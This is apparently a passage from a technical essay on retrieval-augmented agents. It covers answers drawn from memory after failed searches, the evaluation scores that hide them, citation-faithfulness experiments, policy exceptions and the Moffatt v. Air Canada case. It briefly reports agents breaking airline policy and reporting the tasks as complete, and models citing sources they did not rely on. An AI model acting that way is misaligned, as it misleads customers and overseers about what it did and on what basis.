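The models that Chen and colleagues tested rarely fell back on memory when the retrieved passages lacked the answer. For 11% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset, none of the 100 passages contained the right answer. The model copied something from the passages anyway in 82.9% of those cases and wrote an answer of its own in the other 17.1%. About a fifth of the answers it wrote itself were right, so it answered correctly after only about 4% of the failed searches. The same calculation gives about 5% for TriviaQA.

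Those models had learned to copy short answers from text. Newer ones, trained to follow instructions and hold conversations, can be much more likely to fill a gap in the retrieved text from memory, as GPT-4o did with the Boeing 717. This tendency may partly explain the success rate that Do and colleagues found for GPT-5 after failed retrieval.

A strict instruction can stop a model from answering from memory when the retrieved passages lack the answer. One model in *In RAG We Trust?* declined to answer in all 147 runs with off-topic passages. It got 83.7% of the same questions right without documents, but 77.6% with ordinary retrieved passages. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without documents and "Not enough information" with them. It lost eight questions this way, and in all eight the search had failed to find the answer.

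The six-point gap is approximate because the closed-book test needed a different instruction. The 147 runs also covered only 37 distinct questions, and a larger model might not follow its instructions so completely. Still, the results show that a model does not automatically use memorised knowledge to make up for failed retrieval. In these runs, the instruction made every retrieval failure visible, but it also suppressed answers that the model had memorised. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the task.

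### When searching replaces a right answer

An agent can also know the answer, search, and then get it wrong. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* includes a measure of this, the *parametric suppression rate*. If *C* is the set of questions a model answers correctly closed-book and *W* is the set it answers wrongly after searching, the rate is

PSR = |*C* ∩ *W*| / |*C*|

Eleven model set-ups, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were tested on 1,186 chemistry questions that required up to four linked facts. When they searched, they got wrong an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly closed-book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 2.7%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 3.4%. The rate was 11.7% for Llama 3.3 70B and 14.1% for Mistral Large, which knew about 383 of the answers closed-book and got roughly 54 of them wrong when it searched.

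The experimenters take the low rates as a sign that the Claude models can tell when to ignore irrelevant text. That may be so, but the measure cannot establish it, because a model could also score well by searching well. For many questions in *C*, the search will have found the right evidence, so the model had no conflict to resolve. Measuring resistance to bad text would require counting only the questions on which the search went wrong.

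The experimenters also suggest three possible reasons why models abandon correct answers, though they did not test them separately. Models may give too much weight to supplied text, lose confidence when the evidence is fragmentary, or be misled by an early irrelevant result.

The program instructed the models to base their final answers strictly on the retrieved passages, but GPT-5 may not always have done so. It often stopped after a single search, even on questions that required three or four linked facts. The experimenters interpreted this as GPT-5 risking an answer from memory. On questions it had failed when given all the gold evidence at once, its answers after one search were right about 64% of the time. The figure was about 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mostly answered early on simpler questions.

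### When the text answers a neighbouring question

A document can be true and look relevant but be about the wrong thing. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked which film officially won Best Picture. The agent finds a true statement about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake, and answers with that film.

To test this, they took questions from four public test sets and wrote a close variant of each question that had a different answer. They then asked agents the original question and mixed documents that correctly answered the variant into the search results. Three agents, built on Tongyi DeepResearch, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, each attempted 100 questions from every set, three times with the added documents and three times without them.

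Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the twelve combinations of agent and test set. Tongyi's accuracy fell most, from 69.3% to 52.0% on the XBench test set, where it gave the neighbouring answer 27.0% of the time. Gemini's accuracy on the same set fell only from 74.3% to 71.0%. In a sample of 100 runs for each agent, Tongyi opened at least one of the added documents in 74 runs and Gemini in 2, although the documents appeared in the search results every time. Gemini's accuracy may therefore have fallen less partly because it rarely opened the added documents.

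Agents were generally more likely to adopt the neighbouring answer on questions they got wrong without the added documents. For Tongyi on XBench, the rate was 41.3% on those questions and 20.7% on the ones it had answered correctly. Some of the difference may reflect mistakes the agent would have made anyway, but it would also be expected if agents follow the text more when they have little memorised knowledge to contradict it. Tongyi also adopted the neighbouring answer more often when the document appeared late in the search (15% of runs) than when it appeared early (9%).

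Neighbouring text sometimes helped. Gemini improved from 43.0% to 52.3% on one test set, and in at least one case it used the neighbouring answer as a clue to the right one. In another case, Tongyi recognised that a number was a molecular weight and not the compound identifier it needed, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong identifier.

This failure resembles the confusion between products or customer groups in a company's policies. A check for false information would not flag the business-account policy, because everything in it is true. If that policy gave 45 days, the kettle customer would get a wrong answer even though the model had learned the right one. If it gave 30 days, her answer would be right, but it would come from the wrong document and not from the model's memory.

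Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the question's conditions fixed and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported before using it. On XBench, the agent then gave the neighbouring answer in 14.3% of runs, down from 20.7%. Its accuracy with the added documents rose only slightly, from 52.0% to 53.7%.

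## How often memory hides retrieval errors, and why standard scores do not show it

Models differ widely in how readily they fill a gap in the retrieved text or reject a false document, so a company has to measure the rate of masked errors in its own agent rather than assume it. Overall accuracy does not show this rate because it combines answers that followed a successful search with answers that followed a failed one.

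### Splitting the accuracy score

Suppose an agent retrieves the right documents for a share *r* of the questions it receives. Its accuracy on those questions is *a*, and its accuracy on the rest, where retrieval failed, is *m*. Right answers after correct retrieval then make up *r* · *a* of all questions, and right answers after a retrieval error make up (1 − *r*) · *m*. Together they give the accuracy score:

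accuracy = *r* · *a* + (1 − *r*) · *m*

As an invented example, let *r* be 0.80, *a* 0.95 and *m* 0.70:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.90

The company sees an accuracy of 90%. But 0.14 of that 0.90, or about 16% of the right answers, followed a retrieval error.

An agent with much worse search could get the same score. If *r* were 0.60 and *m* were 0.825, accuracy would again be 0.57 + 0.33 = 0.90, but about 37% of the right answers would have followed a retrieval error.

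The split also shows why poor search can look harmless when the model is knowledgeable. If perfect retrieval brought every question up to accuracy *a*, overall accuracy would rise by (1 − *r*)(*a* − *m*). In the first example that is 0.20 × 0.25, or five percentage points. If the model knew less and *m* were 0.20, perfect retrieval would add 15 points. A team that judges its search by answer accuracy therefore has less reason to fix it when the model can answer more questions from memory.

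*m* is an upper bound on how often memory makes up for a retrieval error, because it also includes lucky guesses and answers drawn from other documents. In the first example, memory therefore hid a retrieval error in at most 16% of the right answers. *m* excludes answers the model gives from memory even though it retrieved the right document, which count towards *a*.

Some researchers report results for search and reading separately. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that look up facts in records of long conversations. One system, MemU, retrieved only 19.1% of the necessary evidence, but the model used 89.4% of the evidence it received. An accuracy score would not have shown that the weakness was in the search.

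### Right answers from insufficient text

Joren and colleagues measured something close to *m* with models from 2024. They checked whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question, rather than whether the search had found marked documents.

They apply their definition of sufficient context strictly. A reader may combine facts from the text but may not assume a link that the text leaves out. A text that mentions only that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient to answer where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Incomplete or contradictory text also counts as insufficient.

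Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label large numbers of cases automatically. The model received the question and the retrieved text but not the right answer. On 115 cases that people had labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs 93% of the time when its prompt included a worked example and 87% without one. Checking whether the text contained the right answer matched the human labels 81% of the time, and that method works only if the right answer is already known.

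The researchers then tested models on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers can change over time. They report that the large models answered correctly in 35–62% of the cases where the text was insufficient. GPT-4o did best, with 61.4% on MuSiQue. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, answered correctly in 10.1% of these cases on MuSiQue and 6.9% on FreshQA.

The rater found the text insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions, which is enough to apply the split. GPT-4o answered 83.4% correctly with sufficient text and 61.4% without it:

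0.446 × 0.834 + 0.554 × 0.614 ≈ 0.37 + 0.34 = 0.71

Nearly half of GPT-4o's right answers on this set therefore came with text that did not contain enough information.

Joren and colleagues attribute most of these answers to memory, but some remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer closed-book. Their other explanations vary in how much they depend on memory:

- The model may have guessed. Besides yes/no questions, the sets include some that offer two options, such as which of two bands has more members. An ambiguous question can also lead to a lucky guess about its meaning, as when it asks for the spouse of "a cast member" of a film with a large cast.
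- The model may have filled in one missing step. One text identified *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* as a video game and Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series. In other cases it had to remember a missing fact, as with the actress's television role.
- The model may have reasoned further than the rater did. For one question about women's cycling, it had to compare lists of races and winners year by year.
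- The rater may have wrongly labelled the text insufficient, or the grader may have accepted a wrong answer.

The list is qualitative, with no count for each explanation, so it cannot turn the 35–62% into a rate of masked errors.

The rate also depends on the questions and the grading method. On the hand-labelled cases, which Joren and colleagues had chosen to be difficult, five models answered only 7.7% to 23.1% of questions correctly with insufficient text and declined to answer at least half. When the researchers counted only responses that contained the reference answer word for word, the three large models' scores with insufficient text fell to between 20% and 46%.

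### Accuracy after failed retrieval

IRB, a February 2026 benchmark by Do and colleagues, used marked documents, so its figures correspond directly to *a* and *m*. A program wrote 1,000 questions from sentences in recent Wikipedia articles, and the web pages those sentences cited were the gold documents. Retrieval counted as correct only if the five retrieved documents included all the gold documents for the question. The prompt encouraged models to write "I don't know" when they lacked an answer.

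In the table, "known" means the model also answered the question correctly closed-book. The two right-hand columns leave out questions with a false premise, which make up a fifth of the set.

| Model | Right after correct retrieval (*a*) | Right after a retrieval error (*m*) | Declined after a retrieval error | Right after an error, answer known | Right after an error, answer not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
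| GPT-5 | 82.7% | 55.4% | 26.5% | 87.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.4% | 45.3% | 39.3% | 88.2% | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.4% | 41.3% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.2% | 38.4% | 30.6% | 68.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 71.8% | 38.4% | 26.3% | 76.9% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.2% | 35.7% | 38.6% | 82.1% | 45.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70.2% | 33.3% | 30.1% | 77.8% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7% | 29.7% | 52.0% | 68.2% | 41.9% |

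The models' overall accuracies imply that *r* was about 0.76. With that value, between 12% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 17% (GPT-5) of a model's right answers followed a retrieval error.

Do and colleagues conclude that developers should improve retrievers before they improve models. By the formula above, perfect retrieval would add about 10 points to Llama 3.3's accuracy but only about 7 to GPT-5's. GPT-5's accuracy would rise the least because GPT-5 did best after failed searches.

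Memory clearly helped GPT-5 after a retrieval error. It was right on 87.9% of the questions whose answers it knew, compared with 53.7% of those it had failed closed-book. But the second figure is still high, so *m* includes a great deal besides simple recall. GPT-5 answered about 39% of all valid-premise questions correctly closed-book. If it also knew the answers to 39% of the questions on which retrieval failed, about half of its right answers after a retrieval error were on questions it knew.

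The real share is probably lower, because search and memory tended to fail on the same questions. The retriever ranked gold documents lower when they were not in English, and GPT-5's closed-book accuracy on those questions was 31.5%, compared with 41.9% when the documents were in English. The retriever and GPT-5 also did worse on questions about 2025 than on questions about 2024. The closed-book score for a whole test set can therefore overstate how often memory supplies the answer when search fails.

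Retrieving more documents can make the remaining failures harder to see. When GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini received more than five documents in tests by Do and colleagues, both models gave more right answers and more wrong ones, because they declined less often. The extra documents seem to have made them more willing to answer even when the gold document was missing.

These results come from a single run on Wikipedia topics, with short answers and one search per question. A company's *m* will depend on how conventional its rules are. It would be close to zero for the bank in τ-Banking, whose rules are invented, and much higher for a shop that follows common retail practice.

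### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Even when no search is involved, a right answer can be poor evidence of how a model reached it. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports that 50% to 69% of the right answers from three small models came with flawed reasoning. In one example, a model asked for 15% of 80 multiplied 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then gave the product as 12 instead of 16. The two mistakes cancelled out, and 12 is the correct answer.

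The models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning in numbered steps on school mathematics, science questions and HotpotQA, producing 10,734 records. Three larger language models scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and Advani called a record flawed if its average score was below 0.8. On a sample of 500 steps, the judges' agreement had a kappa of 0.657, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

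The rate depends heavily on the 0.8 threshold. One wrong step in four lowers the average to 0.75, which counts as flawed, and two small slips in a four-step answer are also enough. One wrong step in five gives exactly 0.8, so it isn't counted. Qwen had the highest rate, and Advani suggests that its longer explanations gave it more chances to make an error.

The figure does not measure the rate of masked retrieval errors. The models received no documents in most conditions, and in the rest Advani supplied text known to contain the needed facts. A model's written explanation may also differ from the process that produced its answer, since it could recall a fact correctly and then justify it badly.

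The results on HotpotQA are the most relevant, because its questions depend on facts from several documents. Averaged over the three models, 67.9% of right answers on HotpotQA had flawed reasoning, compared with 51.4% on the science questions. Supplying the right text improved the reasoning scores considerably on HotpotQA but made almost no difference on the science questions.

### What common scores would make of the kettle answer

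Companies usually evaluate an agent with some combination of four scores. *Answer accuracy* compares the answer with a reference answer. *Retrieval recall* is the share of gold documents that the search found. If *G* is the set of gold documents for a question and *R* the set retrieved,

recall = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*|

A *grounding score* measures how much of the answer follows from the retrieved text. A *citation check* tests whether each cited document supports the sentence that cites it.

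The kettle customer could get the answer "yes, within 30 days" in at least three ways. In each, we assume the agent cites the document it retrieved.

| How the agent reached the answer | Answer accuracy | Retrieval recall | Grounding score | Citation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It retrieves the business-account policy, which gives no period, and recalls 30 days. | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| It retrieves a business-account policy that gives 30 days and copies the figure. | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
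| It retrieves the consumer policy but recalls 30 days without using it. | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Answer accuracy is no help in any of these cases, since the answer is always right.

Retrieval recall reveals both retrieval errors, but someone must first mark the gold documents, which is rarely possible for live questions. It can also wrongly indicate an error when the agent finds the rule in a document that nobody marked as gold.

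Even with marked documents, separate averages can hide the problem. If a report shows 80% correct retrieval and 90% accuracy, at least 10% of all questions were answered correctly after the search failed, even though both scores look good. This minimum is the amount by which accuracy exceeds *r*. To find out which questions were affected, the staff would have to compare retrieval and accuracy question by question.

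A grounding score detects the original kettle error, because "30 days" does not follow from a policy that gives no period. This makes it the most useful of the four when nobody has marked the gold documents. But someone who sees a failed grounding check next to a right answer may dismiss it as a false alarm, or blame the model for adding a detail when the search was at fault. Averaging can also hide the unsupported figure. If the business policy supported three other statements in the reply, the grounding score would be 75%.

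When the wrong policy happens to give 30 days, the grounding check will pass unless the checker notices that the policy covers a different kind of customer. The check also passes when the agent has the consumer policy but does not use it, because it only measures whether the policy supports the answer. Retrieval has worked in that case, but the agent could give the same answer to the headphones customer even after retrieving the 14-day exception.

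Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, point out that many applications use grounding checks to decide when to fall back on another strategy, but have no consistent way of evaluating those checks. They propose versions of precision and recall to do this. They use "faithfulness" to mean that the passages support the answer. Wallat and colleagues use the same word for citations, but also require that the answer relied on the cited passage, so the faithfulness scores that two products advertise may measure different things.

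Like a grounding score, a citation check cannot show whether the agent took an answer from the document or from memory, and it cannot be done at all if the agent gives no citation. It is also the check that customers can do themselves, by opening the cited document and looking for the claim. If they find it, they will probably assume that the agent got the answer from that document.

### Citations that do not show where an answer came from

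Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the paper with the Berlin example. They add that a model that has memorised Germany's capital might even cite a document about Berlin's nightlife, because the word "Berlin" appears in it.

Some systems write an answer without citations and then search for documents that support it. Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as unfaithful by design, since the documents played no part in writing the answer. They instead tested a model that reads the documents before it answers, which gives it a better chance of citing what it used.

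They reasoned that adding irrelevant material should not change a faithful citation as long as the answer stays the same. Their model was Command R+, which the company Cohere had trained specifically to answer from documents with citations. The questions were 1,444 from Natural Questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered a question and cited passages for particular phrases. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, for example, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages.
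2. The experimenters copied a cited phrase, typically about four word fragments long, to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage among its documents.
4. The experimenters checked whether the new answer cited the altered passage for that phrase.

In one case, researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited the Nixon passage, along with the two original ones, as a source for who played Apollo Creed.

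| Passage that received the phrase | Cases | Cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer | Altered passage cited for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, or reliance. The 57% is the highest of three rates, and the rate for unrelated passages was 12%. These rates exclude cases where the phrase did not reappear, because the experimenters could not compare citations for a missing phrase. As a share of all 702 cases, the 57% becomes 39%.

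The experiment measured how often a model cites a passage after someone has planted the right words in it, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model could also add the planted passage to its existing citations, as it did with Nixon, and the original ones may still have been faithful. A reader would then have one bad source among three, which is a smaller problem than "57% of citations" suggests.

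To check whether the altered passages could have been real sources, the experimenters also took the cases where the model had cited one, gave it only that passage, and asked the question again. It produced the phrase in 14–21% of cases, when they had expected almost none. It might have remembered the answer or taken the planted phrase as a hint. Given only the passages it had originally cited, it produced the phrase in roughly 30–40% of cases, fewer than they had expected. Some of the original citations may have been unfaithful too, but the model's wording also varied whenever its documents changed, which makes comparing two runs less reliable.

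The study used one model and one set of questions, and the paper describes it as small. The model, Command R+, dates from 2024 and ran in a compressed form to fit on a single processor.

### Repeating the test with a control

Wallat and colleagues did not measure how often the model would have cited the same passages without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan added that control in September 2026, in the study with the Heath Ledger example. They ran the model with and without the planted words and subtracted one citation rate from the other:

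attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The control can change the result completely. When the experimenters planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, it cited those passages somewhere in the new answer 79% to 90% of the time. This high rate is not evidence of post-rationalisation, because the passages had been selected for having been cited, and the model cited them every time without the planted words.

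For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the control rate was essentially zero, so the raw rate needed no correction. Qwen2.5 7B cited the altered passage for 14.0% of the claims tested on Natural Questions. The rate was 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, but only 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan could not tell whether the lower rate was due to the type of text or the longer answers.

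These rates are far below 57%, but the tests differed. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original source, while Command R+ could add it to a list of citations. Khan and Bhuyan also used a much smaller model and counted every case, including those where the phrase did not reappear.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding right answers. If that training had taught the agents to cite what they used, their rates should have been lower than Qwen's. On Natural Questions they were between 12.8% and 14.7%, about the same as Qwen's. One agent, R-Search, did slightly worse on the web pages, with 5.9% compared with 2.9%. The experiment could only detect changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The agents were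 also given five passages instead of searching, and they might cite differently when they choose their own documents.

This result is expected when training rewards only answer accuracy. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the agent cites the right passage or the wrong one, so training does not discourage wrong citations.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites a passage with planted words, such as the one about the Batman television episode once it contains "Heath Ledger plays the". They did not check by hand how many cases fit this reading. Because the planted words changed the citation but not the answer, the test also cannot show whether the model took Ledger's name from the article about him or from memory.

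## Why answers from memory fail on exceptions and changed rules

When an agent answers from memory after a failed search, the answer is right only if the organisation's rule matches the usual one. A language model learns mostly from public text written before its training ended, and it remembers best what that text repeats often. An organisation's policy may match that text on ordinary cases but differ from it in many places. The table below lists rules the imaginary shop might have.

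| Type of departure | The shop's rule | Likely answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Exception | Customers can return opened headphones within 14 days | 30 days |
| Threshold | A refund above $500 needs a manager's approval | The agent can issue it immediately |
| Customer group | Members of the loyalty scheme have 60 days | 30 days |
| Jurisdiction | Customers in a neighbouring country have 45 days under local law | 30 days |
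| Recent change | Since last week, the general period has been 21 days | 30 days |

A model may well have learned common exceptions, such as that many shops refuse to take back worn swimwear. The risk arises when the shop's rule differs from the model's closed-book answer, wherever the rule appears in the policy.

The direction of the error affects who notices it. If the answer from memory is too generous, as with the headphones, the mistake may become apparent when the customer tries to return them. If the answer is too strict, a loyalty member who asks on day 40 is told that she is too late. She may accept this, in which case the shop never finds out about the mistake.

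Unlike the other departures, a recent change affects ordinary cases. The kettle answer becomes wrong on the day the shop shortens its general period, even though the model and the search have not changed. If the shop's test questions still have "30 days" as the reference answer, the agent will keep passing them.

### The headphones case, day by day

An agent that relies on memory is often right even when an exception applies. For example, if a shop refunds opened headphones for up to 14 days but the agent remembers a 30-day limit, both limits lead to the same decision for returns made within 14 days or after 30.

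Both rules allow a refund up to day 14 and rule it out after day 30, so the agent makes the wrong decision only between days 15 and 30. If customers' requests were spread evenly over the first 60 days after purchase, memory would give the right decision on 44 of the 60 days, or 73% of the time. An employee who tested the agent with headphones bought last week would see a correct refund and might conclude that the agent knew about the exception. To expose the error, the employee would have to test a purchase made 15 to 30 days earlier, or ask the agent to state the refund period.

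An agent's tools may give no warning when it breaks a rule. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service agents that cancel a non-refundable reservation or change the number of passengers on a booking, against the airline's policy. The booking tool accepts any request in the correct format, so both actions go through without an error, and the agent may report the task as complete.

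### How exceptions disappear in an average

The accuracy split from the previous section shows how little a few exceptions affect the overall score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent retrieves the right document for only half of the exceptions. It answers 95% of those correctly, as it does in ordinary cases. When retrieval fails, memory gives the right answer 10% of the time:

accuracy on exceptions = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525

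Now suppose that exceptions make up 5% of a test set and that the agent's accuracy on the other questions is 0.90:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.525 ≈ 0.855 + 0.026 ≈ 0.88

The agent fails on nearly half the exceptions, but its score is only two points lower than it would be without them. If it failed on every exception, it would still score 0.855. With 200 test questions, chance alone would move the score by about two points in either direction, so the company could not tell the two-point drop from noise.

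Reporting accuracy on exceptions separately would help only if the test contained enough of them. If 5% of a 200-question test are exceptions, there are only ten. An agent that got five of those ten right could plausibly have a true accuracy on exceptions anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

A change to the general rule has a much larger effect on measured accuracy, provided that someone updates the reference answers. In the earlier example, the agent retrieved the right document 80% of the time. It was right 95% of the time when retrieval succeeded and 70% of the time when it failed, for an overall accuracy of 0.90. If a new refund period cut that 70% to 10%, accuracy would fall to 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78. The search would be no worse, but the agent's answers from memory would now usually be wrong.

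In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise average success rates because they don't distinguish an agent that always fails on particular tasks from one that fails equally often at random. The paper proposes twelve other measures and leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

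One of their measures also shows why asking the same question repeatedly may not reveal a wrong answer from memory. For each task, they compute consistency as (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that gives every headphones customer 30 days has *p* = 0 and therefore a perfect consistency of 1. The measure is meant to reward repeatable behaviour, whether right or wrong, so a high value doesn't show that the agent has read the rule.

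### Why exceptions may be harder to retrieve

The example assumed that search finds the right document less often for exceptions than for ordinary cases. One reason to expect this is that companies tend to put exceptions in separate documents, but there are several others.

A company may repeat its general rule in the returns policy, a help page, the order confirmation and a staff guide, but state the exception only once. If a search had a 50% chance of finding each document, independently of the others, it would find at least one of the four copies of the general rule 94% of the time, but the exception only 50% of the time.

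Memory can also make the search worse. A model that associates returns with 30 days may search for "refund period" and stop when it finds nothing to contradict that figure. The customer may not prompt it to look further, because someone who does not know the rule will not know that opening the box matters.

Evidence from healthcare suggests that agents often leave necessary rules unread. *CHI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on administrative work governed by a handbook of policies. Over 6,750 runs, agents opened an average of 29.3% of the policies a task required. In runs that failed because the agent did not follow a policy, the average was 18.5%.

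These figures cover all the required policies, so they do not show that agents miss exceptions more often than general rules. Reading a policy also did not guarantee that the agent followed it. In runs where the agent entered information that contradicted the policy, it had opened 66.4% of the required policies.

Search and memory can fail on the same question. Do and colleagues saw this with foreign-language sources and recent events. A company's unusual rules could have the same effect, because a model is less likely to have learned a rule that is rarely written down, and less likely to retrieve it.

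### Removing the policy

An experiment with *τ-bench*, the test suite to which the fictional bank was later added, shows how much the match between a policy and common practice matters (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). Agents served simulated customers of a shop in 115 tasks and of an airline in 50. The whole policy was in the prompt, so the agents did not have to search for the rules. The experimenters then deleted the policy and ran the agents again.

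| Agent | Retail tasks passed, with → without the policy | Airline tasks passed, with → without the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% → 56.8% | 33.2% → 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.0% → 14.5% | 10.8% → 9.6% |

Without the policy, GPT-4o kept 93% of its retail score. It lost 4.4 points, or about five tasks out of 115. A shop whose agent had lost access to the policy could have mistaken that drop for ordinary week-to-week variation. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o kept only a third of its score.

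Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of rule. The retail rules are simpler and closer to common sense, so they think most of the agents' successes there came from using the tools intuitively rather than from the policy. The airline rules are more arbitrary. For example, the baggage allowance varies with the passenger's membership tier and cabin. GPT-3.5 lost little on the airline tasks, in their view because it could not apply such complicated rules even when it had them.

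The tools may also account for some of the difference, because a few of the rules are built into them. For example, the shop's exchange tool returns an error if the order has not been delivered, so an agent without the policy would still learn that it could not exchange the goods. The airline's booking tool does not check the baggage allowance, and the agent has to enter the number of paid bags itself. Common sense may therefore have contributed less to the retail score than the table suggests.

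The retail policy also has rules that are hard to guess. An agent can call the exchange tool only once per order, so it must first collect all the items to be exchanged. GPT-4o broke this rule in one task even with the policy in its prompt. It exchanged one item and then could not exchange the second.

Like the bank test, this test checks only the final state of the database and whether the agent's replies contain any required information, so it does not show whether agents followed every rule in the tasks they passed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass even if it broke the policy by returning an item without asking for the customer's explicit confirmation.

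GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are old models, and nobody appears to have published the same experiment with newer ones. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to the test, compared two versions of a policy document. The version with step-by-step workflows slightly improved performance in ordinary runs, but this is little evidence of how agents would perform without a policy.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) offers a closer comparison. An agent built on the model GPT-OSS-120B attempted 26 tasks three times each. It passed 46.2% with no policies, 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. Some of these policies were warnings about unreliable tools, and another specified which requests to decline, so the gain reflects more than knowledge of business rules. For the fictional bank, whose rules no model could have learned, agents without documents passed about 2% of tasks.

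### The cost of a wrong answer: Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a chatbot that got a restriction wrong. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued.

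The reply linked to Air Canada's page on bereavement travel. According to that page, the policy does not apply to requests made after travel is completed. Moffatt booked a flight to Toronto and another back, applied for the reduced fare within the 90 days, and did not get it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, and that customers had no reason to know that one part was accurate and another was not. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its information was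 accurate. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

The link to the correct policy did not protect the airline, so other companies may not be able to rely on citations to make up for wrong answers. The amount was small, but a chatbot can repeat the mistake to every customer who asks.

The public record does not establish whether retrieval or memory caused the error. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on the case, points out that the chatbot may not have used AI and could have been following an inaccurate or outdated script. If it was a language model, it might have recalled another airline's practice or retrieved an old version of the page. The case does show that a wrong answer can cost a company money, whatever produced it.

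### Common facts and rare ones

Research on general knowledge suggests that models remember common facts best. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found that a model's ability to answer a question was related to the number of training documents on the subject.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measured the same tendency with PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects ranging from famous to obscure. The experimenters judged each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page, and asked ten models the questions without giving them any documents. The larger models did better, but mostly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular ones, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%.

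When models lacked the knowledge to answer a question, they often gave the most common answer of that type, such as "red" for a question about colour. An agent that tells the headphones customer "30 days" may be doing much the same. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites later work in which popular knowledge actively suppressed less popular knowledge. If that also holds for policies, a model could have been trained on text about a 14-day limit and still answer "30 days".

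The models tested on PopQA are now several generations old, and newer models store more obscure facts than its experimenters expected scaling to achieve. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original text up to the point where the answer would appear, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply the answer. By this measure, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts.

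Calderon and colleagues then asked about the stored facts without the surrounding text, in different wordings and in both directions (for example, where a band first played, and which band first played there). A fact counted as recalled only if the model could answer all four versions of the question. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's recall of facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

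| | Popular pages | Rarely viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled immediately | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain when the model could reason first | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

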